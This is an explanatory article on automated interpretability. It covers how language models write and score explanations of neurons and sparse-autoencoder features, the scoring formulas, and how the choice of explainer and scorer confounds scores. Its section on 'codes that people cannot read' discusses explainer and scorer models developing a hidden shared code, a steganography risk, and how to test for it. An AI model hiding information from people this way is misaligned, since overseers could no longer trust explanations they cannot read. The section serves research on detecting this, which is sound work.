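# How the choice of explaining and scoring models affects automated interpretability scores

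## How language models write and score explanations of neurons and features

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe in ordinary language what the internal units of a neural network respond to, and to test those descriptions without human judges. One language model receives passages of text on which a unit is active and writes a short description of the pattern. A second language model then uses only that description to predict where the unit will be active in other passages. The description's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

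Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network arrives at its output, for instance whether it relies on biased shortcuts, which the output itself may not reveal. They used to inspect units by hand, but networks have too many units for this to be practical. OpenAI introduced the automated method in May 2023 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards but still has 307,200 neurons of the relevant kind. Later papers have used the scores to compare layers, networks and techniques for decomposing networks. Such comparisons assume that a difference between two scores comes from the units, although both scores also depend on the language models that wrote and scored the explanations.

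### Neurons, features and the three models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each neuron produces one number per token, called its activation, and fires on a token when its activation is clearly above zero. Some neurons fire on one recognisable kind of text. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they fire in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits them well. A common hypothesis is that this results from superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of many neurons.

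Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the larger one. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, it takes the vector of activations $x$ at some point in the language model and computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c .$$

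The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $c$ has more entries than $x$, and each entry is one feature. Training adjusts the matrix $M$ and the vector $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the original activations. The second, with a weight $\alpha$ that the researchers choose, penalises activity in $c$, so that only a few features are active on any one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders with up to 262,000 features each, of which a few dozen are typically active at a time. Training does not label the features, so a person or a model still has to work out what each one responds to.

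The procedure involves three models. The subject model is the network whose units, either neurons or features, are being studied. The explainer uses examples of text on which a unit fires to write the explanation, a short natural-language description of what the unit responds to. A person can also fill this role. The scorer uses the explanation to predict where the unit fires, and is usually called the simulator when it predicts a value for every token. The explainer and scorer together are called the evaluator.

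### Simulation: a prediction for every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) described the original procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their subject model was GPT-2 XL, and they used GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, as both explainer and simulator.

Researchers first run the subject model on a large collection of text and record every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the collection held 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the subject model's training data, and that the explainer received the five excerpts with the highest single activation. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 examples and the top 20 instead. Strongly activating passages worked better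 as input to the explainer than random ones.

The explainer receives the excerpts as a list with one token per line, each followed by its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It answers with a phrase, such as "legal terms and court case references", which GPT-4 wrote for a feature from Cunningham and colleagues.

Next comes the simulator, which has the explanation but no activations. Its prompt contains a few solved examples for other neurons, then the explanation, then a new passage in which the word "unknown" stands wherever an activation would be. The simulator does not have to write anything. At each "unknown", the procedure reads off the probability $p_k$ that the simulator assigned to each whole number $k$ from 0 to 10 in that place, and takes the expected value:

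$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_k} .$$

The denominator is needed because the simulator also assigns some probability to words other than these numbers. A simulator that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 10 thus predicts 5, so the score reflects its uncertainty. One pass through the simulator yields predictions for the whole passage, but only if the model's provider discloses the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. Otherwise, a researcher has to use a slower variant with a separate prompt for each token.

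The last step compares the predicted activations $\hat{a}$ with the true activations $a$. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}} .$$

Here $s$ runs over passages and $t$ over the tokens within each, and a bar denotes a mean. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that the sums pool the tokens of all passages, which differs from computing one correlation per passage and averaging. A score of 1 means that the predictions follow the true activations perfectly up to scale, and a score near 0 means that they are of no use. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of activations but not their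 units.

The score also depends on the choice of test passages. Most units fire rarely, so a handful of random passages may contain no activation, which leaves the correlation undefined. Researchers usually avoid this with a top-and-random set, which combines the most strongly activating passages with random ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical set of five strongly activating fragments that the explainer has not seen and five random ones with at least some variation in activation. Paulo and colleagues note that oversampling the top passages biases the score, but that researchers accept this because it makes the score more stable at low cost. Another argument for top-and-random scoring is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation across all text. Atkinson and Feucht treat the score as a check on whether the method would work if polysemanticity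 were solved.

Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score, a better measure for which correlation is a substitute. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model was running and measured how much the model's output changed. This tests whether the explanation captures the behavior that affects the output. They mostly used correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute and correlation tracked it reasonably well.

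Scores vary widely from unit to unit. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one autoencoder, which stores them in arbitrary order. An explanation about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than an explanation with no predictive value. OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the vast majority scored poorly.

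### Detection and fuzzing: yes-or-no questions

Simulation is difficult because the simulator must estimate how strongly the feature activates on every token, in a format unlike ordinary text. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, proposed two simpler tests, which Paulo and colleagues developed further in a 2025 paper. Both tests treat the explanation as a classifier. A good explanation should let the scorer distinguish text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

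For the detection score, the scorer receives the explanation and five passages in shuffled order, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature (1) or not (0). It need not identify where in the passage the activation occurs. In EleutherAI's first version, each feature had 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of its range of activation strength, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. Both designs cover weak activations as well as strong ones, whereas a set of top-activating and random passages mostly leaves out the weak ones.

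Fuzzing tests explanations at the level of tokens. The scorer again receives five passages, but each has some tokens marked with delimiters, and the scorer judges whether those tokens are examples of what the explanation describes. A passage counts as wrong if any mark is wrong. EleutherAI made the wrong items by taking activating passages and marking tokens on which the feature had not fired, as many per passage as the average number of correct marks. Other pipelines also use the name fuzzing but take the wrong items from passages on which the feature does not fire. Chen describes stored runs of this kind on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

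Since the two kinds of item often differ in number, both tests report balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct answers on activating items}}{\text{activating items}} + \frac{\text{correct answers on non-activating items}}{\text{non-activating items}}\right).$$

For fuzzing, correctly marked items replace activating ones, and wrongly marked items replace non-activating ones. Averaging the accuracies on the two classes prevents a scorer from doing well by always giving the same answer. With 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, a scorer that always answered yes would be right on 71 per cent of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the level of chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a random activating item ranks above a random non-activating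 one), so "detection score" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

Detection and fuzzing are easier than simulation for practical reasons. A yes-or-no question about a passage is closer to what language models usually do, it needs fewer solved examples in the prompt, and EleutherAI found that smaller and faster models could give reliable answers. Neither test depends on access to token probabilities. The prompts are also much shorter, which shows in the price. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with two different scorers:

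| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Prices for models of a given ability have fallen a lot since then, but the cost ratios between methods come from the length of the prompts. Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two methods, and about thirty times as much where token probabilities are unavailable.

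Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but they measure somewhat different things. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. The explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because a fuzzing scorer only has to tell marked links from other marked text, whereas the simulator has to predict which parts of the URL the feature fires on. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it named the right kind of token but was far too vague about the contexts. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate explanations against passages, fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, at a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation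 at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

### One feature, scored by hand

EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer misses the condition and writes "the word 'stop'". The invented test set below has two top passages, followed by two that stand in for random ones. Each word counts as one token.

| Passage | True activations | Predicted activations |
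|---|---|---|
| A: please don't stop now | 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| B: it won't stop raining | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| C: the bus stop closed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| D: we ate dinner early | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The 8s are expected values. At each "stop", the simulator gives probability 0.5 to the number 10, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 3, and 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.

For the simulation score, the 16 true activations have a mean of 1 and the predictions a mean of 1.5. The numerator of the correlation is the sum of products minus 16 times the product of the means: (10 × 8 + 6 × 8) − 16 × 1 × 1.5 = 104. The sum of squared deviations is 136 − 16 = 120 for the true activations and 192 − 36 = 156 for the predictions. The score is 104 / √(120 × 156), or about 0.76. This is high for an explanation that leaves out half of the pattern. It illustrates EleutherAI's complaint that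 simulation rewards broad explanations, because the explanation gets credit for every true activation and loses little for the false alarm at the bus stop.

On the detection test, the scorer answers yes to A, B and C and no to D. It is right on both activating passages and on one of the two non-activating ones, so the balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + ½) = 0.75.

In EleutherAI's original design, the correct items in a fuzzing test could be passages A and B with "stop" marked, and the wrong items could be A with "please" marked and B with "raining" marked. The scorer accepts the correct items and rejects the wrong ones, for a perfect score of 1. Randomly chosen wrong marks rarely expose the missing condition. If one of the wrong items had instead been passage C with "stop" marked, the scorer would have accepted it, and the score would have dropped to 0.75.

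If the explainer had written "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", the simulator could have predicted 8 in passages A and B and nothing in C. The simulation score would have been 112 / √(120 × 112), or about 0.97, and the detection score and both fuzzing scores would have been 1.

### One score from three models

In the example, changing only the explainer's phrase raised the simulation score from 0.76 to 0.97 for the same feature. Changing the scorer can also change the score. If a less precise simulator also predicts 4 for the word after each "stop", the first explanation's score falls to about 0.67. If three papers each reported one of these scores for a different subject model, a reader would probably conclude that the models differ in interpretability.

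Papers report an explanation score as a property of the subject model or its units, but the explaining and scoring models also affect it. Because of this confound, the score can change when the subject model does not. Van der Ben and colleagues state that for a comparison to be valid, the scores have to reflect stable properties of the features and not aspects of the evaluation pipeline. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, likewise treat a score as evidence that depends on the explainer, the judging model, the test text and how fine-grained a concept the researcher is looking for.

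Researchers use different evaluators, often for reasons that have little to do with measurement. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator because OpenAI's interface did not return the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* pairs GPT-4 as explainer with GPT-3.5 as simulator for the same reason. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, in both roles for most of their experiments. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a study of a new type of sparse autoencoder, had Google's Gemini Flash predict activations on the same passages used to generate the explanations, whereas Bills and colleagues had used new passages. Each of the simulation studies reports a correlation between −1 and 1, and readers cannot tell from that number alone which models produced it.

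Scores can still be misleading when one strong model fills both roles. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that explainer and simulator should be different models, because an explanation based on a misunderstood concept can still score well if the simulator misunderstands it in the same way. The score then reflects agreement between the explainer and simulator as much as knowledge of the neuron. OpenAI acknowledges the scorer's role in its best results, saying that explanations with scores of at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour "according to GPT-4".

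The confound matters most for claims about model size. OpenAI reported that its technique works poorly for larger subject models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain", and also that average scores rise with the capability of the explainer. A low score on a large network could therefore mean that the network's units respond to patterns no short phrase can capture, or that such a phrase exists but the explainer failed to find it or the simulator failed to apply it. Cunningham and colleagues met the same ambiguity within a single network, where the advantage of their features over other decompositions shrank toward the last layer. They said that sparse autoencoders may work less well there, and that automatic interpretation may be worse at describing late features, which can be more complex and are often best explained by their effect on the output.

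If the explainer and scorer stay fixed while the subject model grows, a change in either cannot have caused the drop in scores, but the same explainer may still make more mistakes on the units of a large network than on those of a small one. Similarly, if a newer study finds high scores on a large network using a newer explainer and scorer, this does not show that large networks have become easier to understand. The cause of the drop matters because OpenAI's stated aim was to interpret its largest models in order to detect safety problems before and after deployment. Better explainers might help achieve that aim if the explainer and scorer are what limit the scores, but they will not be enough if the units of large networks are inherently hard to describe briefly.

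## A formal account of how evaluator errors enter the score

An explanation score depends on the unit $u$ under study, the explainer $E$, the scorer $J$ and the test items $T$. The explainer affects it only through the explanation $e = E(u)$ that it writes, so the score has the form

$$S = S(u, e, J, T).$$

The simple models below help work out when a researcher can attribute a difference in $S$ to $u$. Their formulas follow from stated assumptions and are not published findings about real evaluators.

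### Two losses

The account needs a reference point, which is an imaginary scorer called here the ideal reader. It takes the words of an explanation in their ordinary sense and makes the best predictions that the explanation and the passage allow. If $S^{*}$ is the ideal reader's score on the same items, the distance from a perfect score of 1 splits into two losses:

$$1 - S = (1 - S^{*}) + (S^{*} - S).$$

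The first bracket is the loss from what the explanation leaves out, and the second is the loss from what the scorer fails to infer from it. In the worked example of the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" scored 0.76 with a careful simulator and 0.67 with a less precise one. If the careful simulator stands in for the ideal reader, the first loss is 0.24 and the second is 0.09.

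The explainer causes only part of the first loss. The better phrase in that example scored 0.97, so the explainer's omission lowered the score by 0.21. The remaining 0.03 was lost because even that phrase does not indicate that the feature fires more strongly in one passage than in the other. This remainder may be large for polysemantic neurons and, as Bills and colleagues note, for a neuron that responds to a single concept people have no word for.

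A single score does not show how large each loss is. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to explanation-based scores for this reason, and also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a few words. In their alternative, the evaluator sees four passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. No explanation is written, so nothing is lost in writing it, but the result still depends on how well the evaluator recognises the pattern. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *ConSim*, which studies explanations of models based on human concepts. They separate the quality of the concepts from how effectively an explanation communicates them to users, and find that existing metrics often neglect communication.

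The decomposition also shows which losses an experiment can isolate. Replacing the scorer while keeping the explanations and test items changes only the second loss. Replacing the explainer can change both, because the new explanations may differ in how accurate they are and how easy they are to apply. To isolate the explainer, Van der Ben and colleagues switch between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers and keep Gemini Flash as the scorer, but the scorer's loss can still differ between the two sets of explanations.

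An ideal reader is not always well defined, because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives the example of an explanation that refers to years between 2000 and 2003, which may or may not include the two end years. If a neuron fires on all four years and they are equally common in a detection test, a reader who includes the end years gets a balanced accuracy of 1 and one who excludes them gets 0.75, though neither has misread the phrase. Atkinson and Feucht relay that paper's suggestion to write explanations in a formalism with exact rules of interpretation, such as a programming language. Because a program has only one reading, this would remove the second loss, but the first might grow if the pattern is hard to express in code.

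### Simulation scores

Let $a$ be the true activations, $b$ the ideal reader's predictions and $\hat{a}$ the actual simulator's predictions. A least-squares fit of $\hat{a}$ on $b$ gives

$$\hat{a} = \alpha b + \beta + \varepsilon,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is by construction uncorrelated with $b$. The model assumes that $\varepsilon$ is also uncorrelated with $a$, so that the simulator's errors are unrelated to where the unit really fires. The covariance of $a$ and $\hat{a}$ is then $\alpha$ times the covariance of $a$ and $b$, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

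$$r(a, \hat{a}) = r(a, b) \times r(b, \hat{a}).$$

The observed score is the ideal reader's score multiplied by the simulator's fidelity, which is its correlation with the ideal reader. An explanation that scores 0.60 with an ideal reader scores 0.30 with a simulator of fidelity 0.5 and 0.48 with one of fidelity 0.8. The share of variance explained, which is the square of the score, falls by a larger proportion, from 0.36 to 0.09 with the first simulator and 0.23 with the second.

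Neuroscientists have a related problem when they compare a model with recordings from real neurons. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, point out that the squared correlation is biased because a neuron's response varies from trial to trial. Here the noise is in the prediction rather than the measured response.

The formula holds exactly for the less precise simulator in the "stop" example, which also predicted activity on the word after each "stop". Its predictions correlate at 0.88 with the careful simulator's, and it scored 0.67, which equals 0.76 × 0.88. The assumption fails for a simulator that overlooks the "stop" in "the bus stop closed". That simulator's fidelity is 0.79, so the formula gives 0.60, but its actual score is 0.97. Its error happens to fall on the one passage where the explanation was wrong, so its predictions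 are more accurate than the explanation.

Such luck should be rare over many units. If the ideal reader already uses everything relevant in the explanation and the passage, a simulator with only the same material cannot systematically do better. The assumption is doubtful when the simulator has information from another source, such as the way the test set was built.

Bills and colleagues' procedure includes a calibration step, which fits a straight line to convert the simulator's predictions into realistic activations. Chen proves that this step leaves the correlation score unchanged whenever the fitted slope is positive. The added constant cancels when the mean is subtracted, and the slope cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation. The same argument applies to $r(b, \hat{a})$, so calibration does not change the simulator's fidelity either.

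Calibration is still useful where the size of the activations matters, as when researchers insert simulated activations into the running subject model. A nonlinear adjustment can also change the correlation. Suppose four tokens have true activations 0, 0, 0 and 10 and predictions 0, 2, 4 and 8. Squaring the predictions raises the correlation from 0.88 to 0.97, because it shrinks the predictions on the inactive tokens relative to the prediction on the active one. But no increasing adjustment can change the order of the predictions, so it can't correct a simulator that predicts more activity on the wrong token than on the right one.

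### Detection and fuzzing scores

For yes-or-no tests, suppose the scorer gives the same verdict as the ideal reader with probability $q$ on every item, whether the ideal reader's verdict is yes or no and whether or not it is correct. If the ideal reader is right on a share $t$ of the activating items, the scorer is right on

$$qt + (1-q)(1-t) = (1-q) + (2q-1)t$$

of them. The first term on the left covers items where the scorer agrees with a correct verdict, and the second covers items where it departs from a wrong one. The same holds for non-activating items. Averaging the two classes gives

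$$\mathrm{BA} = 0.5 + (2q - 1)(B - 0.5),$$

where $B$ is the ideal reader's balanced accuracy. An explanation with $B = 0.80$ scores 0.71 if $q$ is 0.85 and 0.77 if $q$ is 0.95. At $q = 0.5$ every explanation scores 0.5.

The model also covers a scorer with a general tendency to answer yes. If the scorer agrees with the ideal reader's yes verdicts with probability $q_1$ and with its no verdicts with probability $q_0$, the same derivation gives the factor $q_1 + q_0 - 1$ in place of $2q - 1$. The formula fails if the scorer's slips depend on the correct answer, for example if they occur mostly on items that the explanation also gets wrong.

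*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides a realistic error rate for human raters. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which images contain the concept named in an explanation. For five neurons of an image-recognition network, the study used clear concepts such as "lizard", for which the dataset's own labels gave the right answer. The raters disagreed with these labels, which stand in for the ideal reader's judgements, 13 per cent of the time. With $q = 0.87$, an explanation that would receive a balanced accuracy of 0.80 from the ideal reader would receive 0.72.

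The same error rate can lower a correlation much more. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that even a small error rate can ruin the correlation for a rare concept, because false positives outnumber true positives. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images and raters err on 13 per cent of them. They correctly mark 87 images as containing the concept and wrongly mark 1,287, so their marks correlate with the truth at only 0.21. If the concept appeared in half of the images, the correlation would be 0.74. The scorer's fidelity in a simulation test therefore depends on how often the unit fires in the test set, and an equally good explanation of a rarer feature can score lower. Rarity does not affect balanced accuracy as long as the error rates stay the same.

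### Shift, compression and interaction

Changing the evaluator can affect a set of scores in three ways. A shift adds the same amount to every unit's score. Compression moves every score towards chance by the same proportion, which preserves their order. An interaction changes some units' scores more than others'. The invented simulation scores below illustrate each one.

| Feature | Reference evaluator | Shift of −0.10 | Compression by half | Interaction |
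|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A shift preserves the order of the features and the differences between their scores, so two groups of features scored by the same evaluator can still be compared. However, it changes the absolute levels. Two of the three features score above 0.35 with the reference evaluator, but only one does after the shift. If one study used the reference evaluator and another the shifted one, their averages would differ by 0.10 for identical features.

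Both formulas produce compression when fidelity or $q$ is the same for every unit. The features again keep their order, and the ratios of their scores measured from chance stay the same, so feature 1 is still three times as far above zero as feature 3. However, the differences between scores shrink, and the number of features above a threshold can fall sharply. Compression also makes the order harder to measure, because the random error from a limited number of test items does not shrink with the scores.

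Oikarinen and colleagues found something close to compression when they replaced an automated scorer, the image-and-text model SigLIP, with human raters. On a vision transformer, the average correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.15 for the best of five explanation methods and from 0.10 to 0.07 for the worst, and the ranking of the five did not change. On a second network, the best and worst methods also kept their ranks, but another method rose from fourth to second when the scores used human labels alone. The raters covered only 100 neurons per network, so sampling may explain some of these changes.

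An interaction arises when fidelity varies from unit to unit. In the last column of the table, fidelity is 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three features, and feature 2 overtakes feature 1. In general, the scores then can't be relied on to rank units. A comparison of two groups is valid only if the scorer loses about as much on both. This condition is hard to meet for subject models of different sizes, because their units may differ in how hard they are to describe and recognise.

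Compression plus noise can look like interaction. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracies on 56 features correlated at 0.58 to 0.65 with those of four stronger models, which correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another. But the 8B model was right only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and 65 per cent for people. If its accuracies were human accuracies compressed towards chance, two features 45 points apart for people would be only 7 points apart for the model. With 100 prompts per feature, the standard error of each accuracy is about 4 points, so noise alone would reorder many of the features. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the small model finds different features easy.

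### Why a vague explanation can beat a precise one

Fidelity can also vary between two explanations of the same unit. For EleutherAI's "stop" feature, an ideal reader would score 0.97 with the full explanation and 0.76 with "the word 'stop'". The full explanation requires a simulator to check the preceding word each time. If a weak simulator has a fidelity of 0.95 on the short phrase but only 0.70 on the full explanation, the short phrase scores 0.72 and the full explanation 0.68. With a stronger simulator that reaches 0.95 on both, the full explanation scores 0.92 and the short phrase 0.72. The better explanation scores higher only if the simulator's fidelity on it is at least about four-fifths of its fidelity on the vaguer one.

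Human scorers may have the same bias. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that raters without specialist knowledge might favour simple descriptions over complex concepts, and suggest recruiting experts to rate the complex ones. Atkinson and Feucht repeat the criticism that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. A weak scorer is one possible cause, but broad explanations can score well in simulation even when the scorer interprets them perfectly.

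The bias matters more when researchers use scores to choose or improve explanations. Paulo and colleagues propose using scores as feedback to train explainers. If the scorer is weak, this training would favour phrases the scorer can apply easily, even when a more accurate phrase exists.

### Codes that people cannot read

So far the scorer's errors have mostly lowered the score. They can also raise it, if the explainer and simulator attach a meaning to a phrase that people do not. Atkinson and Feucht describe this worry as steganography, the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking text: an explanation might predict a neuron's behaviour successfully but in a way that people cannot interpret. In the simulation model, the remainder $\varepsilon$ is then correlated with the true activations, and with $f$ for the simulator's fidelity the general formula is

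$$r(a,\hat{a}) = f\,r(a,b) + \sqrt{1-f^2}\;r(a,\varepsilon).$$

If the explanation would score 0.60 with an ideal reader and fidelity is 0.5, the first term is 0.30. A correlation of 0.35 between $\varepsilon$ and the activations adds another 0.30. The total would then match the ideal reader's score of 0.60, but half of it would come from something the explanation does not convey to a person.

Bills and colleagues, who employed contractors to write and evaluate explanations, tested for this by checking the scores against human preferences. They found that people prefer the explanations that score well. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which scores come mainly from a private code, since people who could not read the code would have no reason to prefer high-scoring explanations. It is weaker evidence about how much a code might add to the scores, because preferences only rank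 explanations, and the ranking could stay the same even if a code raised every score.

Paulo and Belrose provide indirect support. People mostly found features more interpretable than the language models did, which suggests that the models were not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But their test used no explanations, so it could not have revealed a code in the wording of explanations.

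A more direct test is to rewrite the explanation without changing its meaning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, in a setting where a code is more likely to develop. They jointly trained one model to describe a whole activation vector in words and a second to reconstruct the vector from the description, rewarding accurate reconstruction without requiring the text to be readable. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, and this loss did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences reduced it much more, but summarising removes information as well as any code.

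The result depended on Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first training both models on ordinary text summaries. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers expect that enough further training would produce a code. Bills and colleagues prompted their explainer and simulator rather than training them together, so the pressure towards a code was much weaker. That pressure would increase if researchers trained an explainer to maximise a particular simulator's score.

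Paraphrasing cannot reveal every shared error. If both models make the same mistake about a concept, a paraphrase preserves it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that false statements can be useful to the reading model. Their descriptions sometimes included a specific detail that fitted the text's theme but was absent from the text, and deleting such a claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated falsehood. An explanation can therefore help a scorer through its associations even when it is inaccurate.

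## Experiments that change the explaining model

Researchers can measure how much the explainer affects a score by having several explainers describe the same units in a subject model, then scoring all the explanations with the same scorer and test passages. Any difference in the scores then comes from the explanations.

Bills and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind in 2023, on neurons of GPT-2 XL. Scores rose slowly as the explaining model became more capable, as Atkinson and Feucht note, and OpenAI reported that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people. Most of the explanations were poor, however. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average score of 0.15 and adds that the human explanations also scored low.

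OpenAI also raised scores without replacing GPT-4. Researchers asked it to generate possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revise the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. How well an explainer performs therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model, and in several later experiments the procedure mattered at least as much.

### Larger explainers and an apparent plateau

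In 2024 EleutherAI compared explainers on features of GPT-2. The models explained 350 features and one researcher explained 35. Llama 3 70B scored the explanations. Better models wrote better explanations, and open models did somewhat worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Paulo and colleagues then ran a larger comparison on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used more than 500 features from an autoencoder with 131,000. For each feature, the explainer model received 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after each passage. Llama 3.1 70B then scored every explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. The table gives the median scores. The number before "B" in a model's name is its approximate number of parameters (adjustable values) in billions.

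| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The embedding score uses a small model with 400 million parameters as scorer instead of a large language model. This model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the score measures how well each passage's similarity to the explanation separates activating from non-activating passages. Random guessing would score 0.5.

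Replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B one raised the median fuzzing score by 0.06 and the median detection score by 0.04. The 8B model still achieved most of the 70B model's gain over random explanations. Its explanations scored 0.19 above random ones on both tests, compared with 0.25 on fuzzing and 0.23 on detection for the 70B model. Scores varied much more between features than between explainers. With Llama 70B as the explainer, the middle half of the features ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 on fuzzing.

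Claude did no better than Llama 70B on fuzzing and only slightly better on detection. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to saturate. They also note that Claude's explanations might have been better with prompts optimised for it, since it was given a prompt suited to Llama. All three models date from 2024, so the plateau is weak evidence about the explainers available now.

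Another possible cause is the text the explainers received. An explainer that is given only 32 tokens cannot identify a feature that depends on text further back, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss such features. With Llama 70B as the explainer, increasing the number of passages from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, half the gain from replacing the 8B model with the 70B one. Using 60 passages gave no further improvement.

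Llama 70B scored both its own explanations and Claude's, so the choice of scorer could also hide an advantage for Claude. Shrinking all score differences by the same proportion could not erase the gap between Claude and Llama 70B while leaving 0.06 between the two Llama models, so Llama 70B would have to be worse at applying Claude's explanations in particular. The embedding scores, which don't depend on Llama, hint at this by putting Claude 0.03 ahead. This evidence is weak because embedding scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings of explanations, less than half that of fuzzing.

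The human row is based on only 100 features. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the spread that Paulo and colleagues report implies a margin of error of about ±0.04 for the difference between the human and Llama 70B on fuzzing. The experiment could therefore miss a true difference of a few points in either direction.

The human's lead over Claude looks larger on simulation, at 0.06, but it is hard to tell how reliable it is. All the simulation scores come from 100 features, and Paulo and colleagues give interquartile ranges of 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude and 0.32 to 0.39 for the human. These ranges are surprisingly narrow, given that the same paper discusses individual features with simulation scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. If they describe the spread across features, the lead is far too large to be chance, but if they describe uncertainty about the median, it is only about one standard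 error.

### Different prompts for the same explainer

Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain neurons better when the examples are easier to read. Their simplest prompt, called Summary, replaces OpenAI's original list of tokens and activations with ordinary text followed by the tokens with high activations. It also shortens the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

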